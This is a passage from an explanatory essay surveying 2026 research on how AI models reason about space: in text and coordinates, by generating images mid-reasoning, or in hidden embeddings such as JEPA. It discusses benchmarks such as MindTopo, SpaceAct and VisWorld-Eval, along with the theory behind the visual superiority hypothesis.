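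This is a serious objection to the idea that a model needs only a good enough tool, but a weaker objection to reasoning in text. The program had the position of every cube but sent back a picture, so the model had to read a shape off an image, the one thing it was bad at. If the program had sent the list of cubes, the model could have checked the 24 orientations, or written a program to do so. But this only works when someone has already turned the object into a list of cubes, and a person or model looking at a photograph of a stack has no such list.

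### GPT-6 Astra against people

Models have improved a good deal since GPT-5.2. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with people and specialised vision programs on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96.0 on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, where people scored 95.8, and 89.6 on three-dimensional problems and problems that combine several views, where people scored 94.1. The next-best model, Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 89.1 on the two-dimensional problems, and none of the other five models exceeded 77.2 on the three-dimensional ones. Each score can combine several benchmarks or parts of them, so it is hard to say exactly what it covers, and the human figures come from the benchmarks' original reports.

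GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it had to measure something. Its error in estimating depth was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for a specialised program, and its error in reconstructing a 3D scene from several pictures was 1.40, compared with 0.61. When it had to mark the place in a 3D scene that a phrase referred to, it scored 73.8 and people scored 95.0. Rasheed and colleagues summarise this as more progress in understanding what a picture shows than in measuring or reproducing it accurately. This is a problem for reasoning in coordinates, because a model needs the measurements before it can work with them.

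Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, tested something that doesn't depend on exact measurement. Topology concerns relations that survive bending and stretching, such as whether a path is unbroken, whether a fence encloses a sheep, or whether a rope has a knot in it. They wrote 13 kinds of task, each with an Easy and a Hard level. Some ask a question about a picture, and others ask the model to reach a goal by making moves, with a new picture after each. Some of the scores on the Easy level, in per cent, were:

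| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Say which points in a flat maze connect | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| Turn pieces of pipe until they all connect | 99.3 | 100 |
| Swap lettered tiles into a target order | 100 | 100 |
| Answer questions about knotted and linked ropes | 88.7 | 92.0 |
| Count the holes that go right through a board | 66.7 | 99.6 |
| Answer questions about sheep inside fences | 59.3 | 96.3 |
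| Identify or compare the order of beads on a tangled string | 52.0 | 93.0 |
| Move the ends of ropes until none of them cross | 18.0 | 100 |

Across all the Easy tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.3% on questions and 81.9% on tasks with moves, compared with 94.2% and 99.9% for people. Two months earlier, in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 34.8% and 39.2%. GPT-6 Astra matches people when the scene is a grid that one could type out, such as the maze, the pipes and the tiles, but falls far behind when it has to follow a curve through a tangle or work out what happens to ropes as they move.

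The human scores may be higher than ordinary people would get, because they come from five professional annotators who had watched training videos, worked through 300 practice examples and passed a qualifying round. Part of the gap in counting holes may also come from a misunderstood rule. A hole with a bar across the middle counts as two, and such holes appear only in the most difficult of three settings, which supplies a third of the Easy boards and all of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra got exactly two thirds of the Easy boards right and none of the 150 Hard ones, the same scores a model would get if it saw everything correctly but counted each barred hole as one.

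On the Hard level, GPT-6 Astra's average on the tasks with moves fell from 81.9% to 17.7%. Its score on the tile puzzle, the most interesting case for the text view, fell from 100% to 2.7%. The Easy version has 15 tiles on a 4 by 4 board, any tile can jump to the empty square, and the shortest solutions take 11 to 18 moves. The Hard version has 24 tiles on a 5 by 5 board, a tile can jump only along its own row or column, and the shortest solutions take 40 to 44 moves. Five rows of letters are easy to write down, so a failure to record the state can hardly explain the drop. Ge and colleagues solved every board with a search program, and a model that wrote and ran such a program would presumably have done far better than one that had to choose its moves one at a time from pictures. They also limited replies on the question tasks to 2,048 tokens, which may have lowered scores, since longer reasoning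 helped GPT-5 so much with the umbrella puzzles.

### What the scores leave open

None of these results shows that GPT-6 Astra solves spatial problems by reasoning in text. Both sets of tests gave the model images, which it can look at again while it reasons, so it doesn't have to rely on a written description. It may also use tools. Rasheed and colleagues tested some tasks with tools and some without, and found that tools helped with counting, where the model can point to each object before adding up. For some of the depth maps, the model wrote code to produce the map. Getting the right answer by writing a program supports the view that code is a good medium for spatial problems, but a benchmark score alone doesn't show whether the model did so.

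The companies also say little about how their models work, and users generally see only a summary of the reasoning, if they see any. Even in the umbrella study, McCarty and Morales could only infer that the models generated no images on the way to an answer, partly because the answers cost too little to have involved generating any. This inference is reasonable but indirect, and it doesn't rule out that training on images had taught the models what a D on its side looks like.

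More reasoning usually helps, as it did when Rasheed and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting on two-dimensional spatial problems, though in some of their tests the higher setting cost up to 13 times as much for a small gain. But a longer chain of thought adds both words and computation in the hidden states, so these results don't show which of the two helped. Changing a model's input and seeing whether its performance changes is more informative than another score.

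### Supplying the state as numbers

*SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of change. Its benchmark has models build with interlocking bricks, solve mechanical puzzles and steer objects through narrow gaps in a simulator. The models see pictures with rulers in them but receive no coordinates. They can move the camera to look from other angles, and they have up to 100 turns. A solved task scores between 40 and 100, depending on the number of moves, turns and collisions, and an unsolved one scores at most 35. On the 44 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 79.1 and solved 93%, GPT-6 Astra averaged 65.0 and solved 84%, and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 42.1 and solved 66%. The other seven models averaged 16.6. The baselines are programs that play at random, greedily or from a known solution, so the scores don't show whether the models do as well as people.

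For eight tasks, Shi and colleagues then gave models extra help. In one condition, they added a high-level plan of roughly which turns to make and where to go, but not how far. In another, they added the plan, the layout in text and, at every step, the exact position and orientation of the object the model was moving. The models still saw the pictures and chose every action.

| | No help | Plan | Plan and exact state |
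|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest models: score | 65.1 | 80.3 | 96.6 |
| Three strongest models: tasks solved | 82% | 95% | 100% |
| Three strongest models: collisions per task | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Four weaker models: score | 10.9 | 35.3 | 81.8 |
| Four weaker models: collisions per task | 21.5 | 28.0 | 4.6 |

This is the best evidence here for the text view. When the models had both the plan and the state in numbers, the strongest three solved every task, in about 5 turns instead of 37, and the weaker four solved 91%. The models could turn coordinates into precise three-dimensional movements without a motion-planning program. The plan alone helped the weaker models much less, except on two tasks that mostly require search. No condition gave the models the state without the plan, so we can't tell how much the numbers would have helped on their own.

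The result also shows a weakness in this view, because the exact numbers came from the simulator. In a kitchen or a workshop, a model has to get them from a camera. This step, where GPT-5.2 failed with the cubes, is why the numbers matter so much for robot control. An advocate of images could also point out that Shi and colleagues compared exact numbers with numbers that the model had to read off pictures, not with an equally precise drawing of the scene. Such a drawing, for instance one from the best angle with the gaps marked, might have helped just as much.

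A model can sometimes recover the state without seeing it. When Shi and colleagues removed the pictures and left only text feedback, the strongest models' average score on five tasks fell from 73.9 to 17.7. But on three of the five, they still succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 89% with pictures, because each collision revealed where an obstacle was. They collided with things nine times as often and in effect built a map from the collisions. On the other two, a sliding-block puzzle and a balancing task, one collision reveals little about the whole, and their success rate fell from 83% to 17%.

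One task in the benchmark hides a spiral wire behind a screen, and the model has to move a ring along it using a shadow, a mirror and the places where the ring gets stuck. Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max both treated each blocked move as a measurement of where the wire was. Claude Opus 5.5 revised its written estimate of the wire's shape after each collision and finished in 34 turns with 15 collisions. Qwen 3.8 Max read the slope in the shadow with the wrong sign and got the rule about contacts backwards. It hit the wire 93 times and stopped less than halfway along.

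## The case for generating images while reasoning

Shi and colleagues' simulator could supply exact coordinates, but a robot in a kitchen gets pictures from a camera. Some researchers think that a model that receives pictures should also reason with them, by drawing what it expects to see and reasoning from the drawing. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed this under the name "Thinking with Generated Images". In January 2026, Wu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, set out a theory of when generating images should help and tested it on seven tasks.

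Their visual superiority hypothesis covers only tasks grounded in the physical world. For those tasks, it holds that generated images give a model states that are "more informative and knowledge-rich" than written ones. The claim that images are more informative is close to Hu and Shu's point about the leaf, that words are ambiguous while a picture shows positions and movement directly. The claim that they are richer in knowledge is newer. People can sketch the path of a thrown ball without calculating anything, because they learned how balls move by watching them. The internet has many videos of people folding paper but few detailed written accounts of where each part of the sheet goes. A model that learned to generate images and video may therefore contain knowledge about folding that it could not have learned from text.

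The two claims are independent. A list of coordinates for ten blocks contains as much information as a picture of them, so the case for drawing such a scene depends on what the model has learned from pictures, or on pictures being easier to use.

Wu and colleagues also draw on psychology, citing Allan Paivio's dual-coding theory, in which the mind has separate verbal and visual codes that often work together, and a finding that people with aphantasia do worse at visual search. This gives their case some support, but people with aphantasia often do as well as others at mental rotation, which is closer to the tasks in question.

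### How a model draws in the middle of its reasoning

Wu and colleagues ran their experiments on BAGEL, an open unified multimodal model from ByteDance. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the model in detail. BAGEL contains two networks of equal size. One handles text and the images the model reads, and the other handles the images it generates. Both work on a single sequence of tokens, and at every layer each can use what the other has computed.

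BAGEL writes text one token at a time, like any language model. To draw, it produces a special marker that opens an image, and another marker closes it. *Visual-OPSD* (2026) describes this arrangement for a model built on BAGEL, which can switch between writing and drawing within one chain of thought.

The model draws by producing a compressed array of numbers, which a separate, fixed network turns into a picture. The same network can also compress a picture into such an array. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the array has 262,144 numbers, a twelfth as many as the original, and the model handles it as 4,096 tokens. To draw, the model starts with an array of random numbers, which would look like static if decoded. It estimates the direction of the finished picture from the current noisy array, the question, and everything written and drawn so far. The program moves the array a little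 way in that direction and repeats the process until the noise has gone.

The network learns to do this from real pictures. Training takes a picture o and some random noise ε and mixes them:

oᵗ = t·o + (1 − t)·ε

The mixture goes from pure noise at t = 0 to the clean picture at t = 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the picture, which gives the direction to follow when generating an image.

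Once the picture is complete, BAGEL replaces the noisy versions in the sequence with two representations of the finished picture. One is the clean array, which preserves fine detail. The other comes from the encoder BAGEL uses to read images, and it captures more of what the picture shows. The next written step depends on both representations and all the earlier text, so in the notation of pairs (r₁, o₁), (r₂, o₂) and so on, r₂ depends on the question, the original image, r₁ and o₁. An early mistake in a drawing can therefore affect everything after it, as an early mistake in writing can.

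BAGEL's training data included 45 million examples made from video and 1.6 billion image-caption pairs for learning to generate images. Deng and colleagues chose video partly because it shows how things persist and change over time, which is the sort of knowledge the hypothesis depends on.

### Two sources of error

Wu and colleagues expect a world model to have two abilities, which they write as probabilities. Reconstruction is p(oₙ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₙ), the probability of a new observation from a chosen viewpoint, given the existing observations. Simulation is p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ), the probability of the next observation, given the observations o and actions a so far.

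One of their examples of reconstruction gives the model two photographs of different parts of a room and asks where a potted plant in the first is relative to the camera in the second. The model drew the view after a 45-degree turn to the left, which contained nothing from the first photograph. It then drew the view to the right, which included the window and chair that stand beside the plant, and answered "front right". The drawings can make a conclusion easier to reach, much as the 18 subtractions did for the touching blocks, but they contain no new evidence about the room, because the model made them from the two photographs and what it had learned about rooms.

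Their Theorem 1 concerns how far a model's answers are from those of an ideal reasoner. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero if they are the same. If the ideal reasoner is certain of an answer and the model gives that answer a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit, and if the model gives it 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits. Let Q be the question, I the input images, A the answer and H the number of steps. Let p be the ideal reasoner's probabilities and p_θ the model's. Then

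KL(p(A | Q, I) ‖ p_θ(A | Q, I)) ≤ Σᵢ E[KL(p(rᵢ | Rᵢ) ‖ p_θ(rᵢ | Rᵢ))] + Σᵢ E[KL(p(oᵢ | Rᵢ, rᵢ) ‖ p_θ(oᵢ | Rᵢ, rᵢ))]

where Rᵢ is everything before step i and E is an average over the ideal reasoner's chains. The first sum runs over the H reasoning steps and the answer, and adds up the reasoning errors. The second runs over the H observations and adds up the world-modelling errors.

The proof is short. The error in the answer cannot exceed the error in the chain and answer together, because ignoring the chain cannot create new differences. The probability of a whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its KL divergence splits into a sum with one term per part.

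Theorem 1 implies a trade-off. A model that never records the state has no world-modelling error, but its reasoning steps are harder because it has to work out every change without a record. As an invented example, suppose a model must unfold a sheet of paper four times. Without a record, each of the four steps and the answer contributes 0.5 bits of reasoning error, for a total of 2.5 bits. If drawing the paper at each step cuts each of these errors to 0.1 bits but adds 0.2 bits of world-modelling error per drawing, the total falls to 1.3 bits. If the model draws badly and each drawing adds 0.6 bits, the total is 2.9 bits, which is worse than not drawing.

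This is only an upper limit, so a smaller total doesn't guarantee better answers. The limit is probably especially loose for images, because the second sum counts every difference between a drawing and the correct one. For example, drawing the sheet of paper in a slightly wrong shade of white adds to the error but doesn't change the number of holes.

Yann LeCun makes a stronger version of this objection. He has called generating pixels to model the world for action "wasteful and doomed to failure", and would rather have models predict abstract states that leave out irrelevant detail. In the slides *World Models and Human-like Reasoning*, Wu (2026) replies that nobody has an objective signal for learning such states at scale, whereas pictures and text exist in enormous quantities and together provide both concrete detail and abstraction.

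The claim about knowledge has a theorem as well. It bounds how much worse a fine-tuned model does on a task than the best possible version of that model:

excess error ≤ 2ε + L · max(0, √(4·TV(P, Q)/μ) − r)

TV(P, Q) measures how different the task's data (Q, in this formula only) are from the model's original training data (P). The radius r is how far fine-tuning can move the model from its starting point, ε is the error from having a limited number of examples, and L and μ are constants that describe how quickly errors change as the model changes. If the task's data are similar enough to the original training data, the second term is zero. Wu and colleagues argue that paper folding resembles the original data more closely in pictures than in words. However, pictures are also more complex to learn, which makes the first term larger, and the paper does not measure the resemblance or the complexity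 for either medium. The theorem therefore explains how the hypothesis could be true, but experiments are needed to test it.

### Seven tasks and three ways of reasoning

Their test suite, VisWorld-Eval, has five tasks about simulation and two about reconstruction (the cube stacks and the real scenes).

| Task | What the model has to do | Training examples | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | Count the holes in a folded, punched sheet after unfolding it | 2,357 | 480 |
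| Multi-hop manipulation | Follow instructions to add, remove or change objects, then answer a question about the layout | 2,000 | 480 |
| Ball tracking | Say which numbered hole a bouncing ball will enter first | 2,254 | 1,024 |
| Maze | Find a route through a 5 by 5 grid | 8,448 | 480 |
| Sokoban | Push one box onto a target | 7,715 | 480 |
| Cube projection | Count the cubes of one colour visible from a side not shown | 2,500 | 480 |
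| Real scenes | Work out positions from several photographs of a place | 10,661 | 522 |

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL on worked solutions to each task, in up to three versions that differed in how they recorded the state. In paper folding, the visual version includes a picture of the partly unfolded sheet after each step. The verbal version replaces each picture with two grids of symbols, one for where there is paper and one for the shape of the hole in each cell. The implicit version leaves out both. In the maze and Sokoban, the implicit version replaces every coordinate with a placeholder. For most tasks, fixed rules or a search program generated the solutions, and another language model then rewrote or explained them in more natural language.

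After training with pictures, BAGEL scored as follows, according to Wu and colleagues, who also tested larger models without any training on the tasks:

| Accuracy (%) | BAGEL, untrained on the task | BAGEL, trained with pictures | Gemini 3 Flash, untrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper folding | 11.2 | 39.2 | 25.6 |
| Multi-hop manipulation | 31.6 | 66.6 | 75.4 |
| Ball tracking | 19.4 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
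| Cube projection | 26.8 | 76.8 | 52.7 |
| Real scenes | 27.2 | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 70.6 | 73.9 |
| Sokoban | 0.2 | 39.3 | 99.3 |

A small model that draws can beat a much stronger one on paper folding and cube stacks, although Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model. The table doesn't show how much the pictures contributed, since thousands of worked examples would have helped BAGEL in any medium. Measuring their contribution requires comparing the three versions. Wu and colleagues found that pictures clearly beat the purely written versions on paper folding, multi-hop manipulation, ball tracking and cube projection. The pictures also helped with some questions about real scenes, but gave no notable improvement on the maze or Sokoban.

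### Paper, cubes and rooms

The paper-folding result supports the claim about knowledge most directly. Wu and colleagues also trained BAGEL on random samples of 500 and 1,000 of the 2,357 examples, and found that pictures matched the accuracy of written grids with less than a quarter of the examples. Each picture example takes more compute to train on, though, because it is much larger. BAGEL generated these pictures at 256 to 1,024 pixels across, so each took between 256 and 4,096 tokens, while two grids for an 8 by 8 sheet have 128 entries in total.

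In one written solution, the model had to reflect a right-pointing triangle across a horizontal crease. It wrote that the reflection pointed downward, but the triangle should still point right. Wu and colleagues found that the model trained with pictures could draw an unfolding step correctly even when the sentence describing the step was wrong. One would expect this if the model had learned about folding from pictures separately from what it had learned in words.

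In the cube projection task, the model sees a stack of cubes from a corner and from two sides, and has to work out the view from another side. Wu and colleagues compared the intermediate views the model generated with the correct ones for stacks of different sizes, judging only shape and not colour. The drawn views scored above 50% at every size, while those written as grids of symbols fell to nearly zero. Pictures also kept an advantage of about 10% in answering the questions, even for stacks of size six, which were bigger than any in training.

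The gap in accuracy between the drawn and written views is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Wu and colleagues checked the grids by string matching, but asked Gemini 3 Pro to compare the pictures. If a grid has to match in every cell, a model that gets each cell right 90% of the time would produce a perfect 5 by 5 grid only about 7% of the time, while a model comparing pictures may overlook a single wrong square. The low score on grids is still striking, because in about half the questions the missing view is the mirror image of one the model can already see, and a one-line program could produce it by reversing each row. The result therefore shows that BAGEL writes grids badly, but not that grids are a bad medium.

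The real scenes come from MMSI-Bench, an existing set of questions about photographs. The comparison here is between pictures and the implicit version:

| Positions of | Implicit (%) | With pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and object | 46.5 | 60.9 |
| Camera and region | 37.3 | 54.4 |
| Camera and camera | 33.1 | 29.6 |
| Object and object | 31.2 | 29.5 |
| Region and region | 31.8 | 31.6 |
| Object and region | 29.1 | 25.8 |
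| All | 34.8 | 38.4 |

Both large gains are on questions that one can answer by turning an imaginary camera until the object or region comes into view, as with the potted plant. The other four scores fell slightly. Wu and colleagues attribute this to BAGEL's poor handling of directions and its often blurred or corrupted drawings, and they expect stronger models to do better. They may be right, but they chose their test to focus on the two kinds of question that improved, so the gains may also depend on training for exactly those questions.

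### Mazes, and a state that the model never writes down

In a maze the state is a single pair of coordinates, and in Sokoban it is two pairs, so words are enough. Wu adds that people usually describe grids with coordinates, so a model has plenty of relevant knowledge in text. The implicit version did slightly better than the other two on the maze, although the text did not give the model its own position.

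Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was keeping track of the position internally. To test this, they trained a small network (a probe) to recover each missing coordinate from BAGEL's hidden states at the placeholder that stood in for it. With five possible values in each direction, guessing gives 20% accuracy. The probe did no better than guessing when BAGEL had random weights. It did better on BAGEL as released, especially in the middle layers, and was nearly perfect after fine-tuning, even though the text of the training solutions contained no coordinates.

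The random-weights version shows that the probe was not simply solving the maze itself. Finding information in the hidden states with a probe does not show that the model uses it. But the model solved most of the mazes, and the only other place it could keep its position was in the moves it had written. Wu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the mazes were small.

### Whether text had a fair chance

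BAGEL might be unusually bad at reasoning in words, because its training put so much emphasis on images. To check, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model built on the same language model as BAGEL, on the written versions of paper folding, cube projection and multi-hop manipulation. It did about as well as BAGEL reasoning in text, and worse than BAGEL reasoning with images. So learning to generate images doesn't seem to have damaged BAGEL's written reasoning. But both models are small, and both may be weak at written reasoning. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), asking BAGEL to reason in text before answering lowered its average accuracy from 62.6% to 57.8%, while reasoning in images did better. The paper attributes this to a bias that words introduce, but whatever the cause, written reasoning that makes a model's answers worse is a weak baseline for judging reasoning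 in images.

Fine-tuning on worked solutions might also have favoured pictures, since language models have improved most at reasoning through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the successful chains are made more likely. Wu and colleagues applied it to the same three tasks. Every version improved, but the gap remained. The method rewarded only the written parts of each chain and kept the drawings close to their original form, so it did not directly improve them. Wu and colleagues think training the drawings as well would help further. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026), which post-trained a unified model for interleaved reasoning, reports gains of 14 points on SAT, a test that requires imagining other viewpoints, and 10.8 on V*Bench, which requires finding small details.

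The more serious gap is that Wu and colleagues did not test verbal states on ball tracking or multi-hop manipulation. They reasoned that models cannot read exact coordinates off a picture or do the arithmetic reliably without tools. On these tasks, then, pictures beat written reasoning that did not explicitly record the state, which is a weaker baseline than a list of coordinates.

In ball tracking, measuring the arrow is harder than calculating the path. Suppose a box is 100 units wide and 100 tall, and the ball starts at (30, 40) and moves two units to the right for each unit it rises. It rises 60 units to reach the top, so without walls it would travel 120 units sideways and arrive at 150. The right-hand wall at 100 reflects the path, so the ball actually arrives at 200 − 150 = 50. This calculation takes a few lines of text. But a model that read the slope as 2.2 instead of 2 would put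 the ball at 38, which is about one hole out if there are eight evenly spaced holes. A drawing of the path has the same problem, since a small error in the angle grows with distance. It would be useful to know whether measuring or drawing introduces the larger error, but this experiment can't show that.

Wu and colleagues also trained their model separately for each task, on solutions that showed it when to draw and what, so it never had to decide whether a picture was worthwhile. They defend this as an estimate of the method's upper limit, since no open model had been built for interleaved reasoning. When Yu and colleagues compared models' answers with and without generated images, two unified models gained on different tasks, so the benefit may vary from model to model without such training. Newer unified models may need less task-specific training. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a model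 that reasons by alternating text and images. It outscored two leading image generators, GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-Pro, on the unfamiliar tasks of one visual-reasoning benchmark.

Models also may not always be able to reason with what they learn by drawing. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) tested whether models could use knowledge learned through image generation to answer questions. Letting the trained models recall images before answering raised their accuracy, but only to 4% for BAGEL, 20% for SenseNova-U1 and 36% for GLM-Omni.

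### Answering with a picture

The idea that some spatial judgements are easier to draw than to write can be tested without a chain of thought. In *Show, Don't Tell*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models 470 questions of 14 kinds, such as which object is closer, where to grasp something and what path to take. Text models answered by giving coordinates or choosing an option. Image generators drew their answers on the picture, for example by marking a region or tracing a path. In most cases, a fixed program then converted the drawing into an answer that the original scoring rules could handle.

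| Score (%) | People | GPT-5.4 (text) | GPT Image 2 (drawing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (counting, depth, size, orientation) | 97.4 | 74.6 | 69.6 |
| Understanding (relations, viewpoints, layouts) | 85.7 | 44.3 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning (several steps, predicted changes, fit) | 77.9 | 56.6 | 41.8 |
| Interaction (grasping, navigation, paths) | 87.6 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Overall | 87.8 | 61.0 | 54.5 |

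GPT-5.4 did better overall, but GPT Image 2 solved 71 of the 192 questions (37%) that GPT-5.4 missed. GPT-5.4 solved 96 of the 217 questions (44%) that GPT Image 2 missed. Both models were correct on 182 questions, and both were wrong on 121. If one could always choose the model that was right, accuracy would be 74%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4 alone.

The 37% can't be read as the share of problems that need a picture. Some of the questions have only a few possible answers, so guessing would solve some of the 192, and so would a second text model or even GPT-5.4 on another try. Wang and colleagues say that the overlap doesn't establish an effect of the medium. Their comparison of written and drawn answers from a single model, SenseNova-Vision-7B, comes a little closer to establishing one. When drawing, the model solved 31% of the problems it missed when writing, although its overall score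 was lower when it drew (32.7) than when it wrote (46.8).

The differences between kinds of question are more convincing. Image generators as a group beat the text models by 19 points on judging depth, and SenseNova-Vision-7B did 50 points better on depth by drawing. Drawing also did better on relations between objects, while text did better on comparing sizes, counting, predicting the result of a change, and deciding whether something fits. Wang and colleagues conclude that pictures work best when the answer can itself be shown in a picture, such as a map of near and far. Of the image models' failures, 88% were readable drawings of the wrong answer, so the models usually misjudged the answer rather than failing to draw it.

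This is only indirectly relevant to the visual superiority hypothesis, because the picture here is the final answer, while Wu and colleagues are interested in pictures that a model draws and then uses. An accurate depth map is a useful state, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model that can draw one could then reason from it.

### Pictures as the only medium

Bian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Reasoning*, went further and asked whether images could replace written steps altogether, even for school mathematics and science questions. They took worked reasoning from existing datasets, removed the answers, and typeset the rest as a compact image, choosing the font size and line width to fill the space. Five models received each question with the reasoning as either text or an image, and had to answer without further reasoning. The table gives their average accuracy over five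 sets of questions. The text versions averaged about 258 tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | No reasoning supplied | Text | Image, about as many tokens | Image, 80% fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4 | 83.0 | 83.2 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.5 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.1 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 70.3 |

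Images did roughly as well as text when they used about the same number of tokens. When the images used a fifth as many tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost as well, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 15 points. Bian and colleagues present this as evidence that images can be more efficient than text.

The efficiency is doubtful because Bian and colleagues estimated image tokens for all five models with the same formula, one token per patch of 32 by 32 pixels. The companies behind the closed models don't disclose how they count image tokens. On one set of algebra problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with images estimated at about 7 tokens, scoring 79.9% compared with 73.2% for the full text. Seven such patches could hardly hold 95 tokens of readable text. The model may have needed only a few cues, as Bian and colleagues suggest, but it may also have used many more tokens for the image than the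 formula assumes.

A picture of typeset sentences is still language, so we learn little from it about whether a picture records a physical state better than words do. Bian and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write out its reasoning for a set of graduate-level science questions, then typeset that reasoning as an image. The model's accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 68.7% when it reasoned in text. Because the model had already written the reasoning as text, any efficiency gain would come only from reading it again.

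In a second variant, closer to drawing, Bian and colleagues gave the problem and the reasoning to Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator, which produced a diagram with a panel for each step. This raised accuracy on the algebra problems to 81.5%, the highest of any method they tried there. The improvement may come from the layout, but the generator also received the problem, so it could have added its own work to the diagram. It also made mistakes that the typeset version could not. In one geometry problem, it misplaced the red line meant to mark the key diagonal.

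## The case for reasoning in hidden numerical states

A model that draws a scene has to put every line somewhere, even when it is unsure where the line goes, and a model that describes the scene in words leaves most of it out. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by having a model keep the state of the world as a long list of internal numbers and predict how those numbers change. The model would turn them into words or pixels only when someone needed to see the result. It would learn which details to keep, such as a table's missing leg, and which to leave out of its predictions, such as the grain of the wood.

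The best-known advocate of reasoning in hidden numerical states is Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for work on the neural networks behind much of computer vision. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said in that lecture, in April 2026, that current AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". That claim is now too strong, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the hardest tasks in Shi and colleagues' simulator while working from pictures. A simulator is easier to handle than a real kitchen, though.

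### How much a child sees

LeCun often supports his case by comparing a child's experience with a language model's training data. In slides for the Brown lecture, LeCun (2026) estimated that a large model is trained on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of text at 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte per second. This comes to 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes, though the slides give 1.1 × 10¹⁴.

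The arithmetic is right, but the slides' conclusion that the child has seen "more data" depends on a difference of about a quarter between two rough estimates. In July, French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quoted the more cautious claim that the child has seen "as much".

If LeCun's own theory is right that most raw visual detail isn't worth predicting, a count of raw bytes exaggerates how much there is to learn from. A child who stares at a wall for a second receives 2 million bytes, nearly all of them the same as in the second before. A reader's comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also objected that such comparisons leave out blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that today's models train on. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun as saying of blind children that "it's touch". But touch would need its own estimate,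 because the optic nerve figures cover only vision.

Results in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, suggest that the amount of data isn't what gives children their advantage. The paper describes a model trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. A robot arm using the model picked up a box in a quarter of its attempts. Children also move about and touch things, which may matter more than the amount of data they take in. The comparison still supports a narrower point, that video is a huge source of information about the physical world and text-only training ignores it.

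### Why not predict every pixel?

Assran and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling across a field of grass. A model can predict the ball's path, but not the exact position of each blade. A model trained to predict pixels still has to predict the blades, and the grass takes up far more pixels than the ball.

Uncertainty makes predicting images harder. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, and a model must predict one picture of what happens next. If training penalises the squared error of each pixel, the best prediction is the average of the two outcomes, which shows a faint ball on each side and matches neither outcome. Modern video generators avoid this by showing one plausible future sharply. According to French Tech Journal, LeCun dismissed that as inventing details and said that the idea of a generative model "does not work in the real world".

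This argument is too strong. Drawing helped BAGEL on paper folding and cube stacks, where each step has only one correct result. When the outcome is uncertain, a planner could draw several possible futures to estimate how often the ball goes left. A better objection is that drawing so many futures takes a lot of computation.

### How a JEPA learns and plans

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of a missing or future part of the input instead of the part itself. V-JEPA 2 learned to do this in two stages and then used its predictions to plan.

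In the first stage, the model receives a video x with many patches cut out. An encoder E turns the visible patches into numbers, and a predictor P uses these to guess the numbers for the missing patches. Training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where y is the complete video, Δ marks the missing places and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder, whose settings are a running average of E's.

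The symbol sg means that training never adjusts Ē directly to bring it closer to the prediction. Without some such precaution, the encoder could give every video the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers giving the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The predictor estimates the next hidden state from the current one and an action. The predictor is a world model in the sense used here, though it uses no words or pixels.

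To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal, such as a cup standing on a plate. The encoder converts this into a hidden state z_g. The planner then looks for the actions a that minimise

‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

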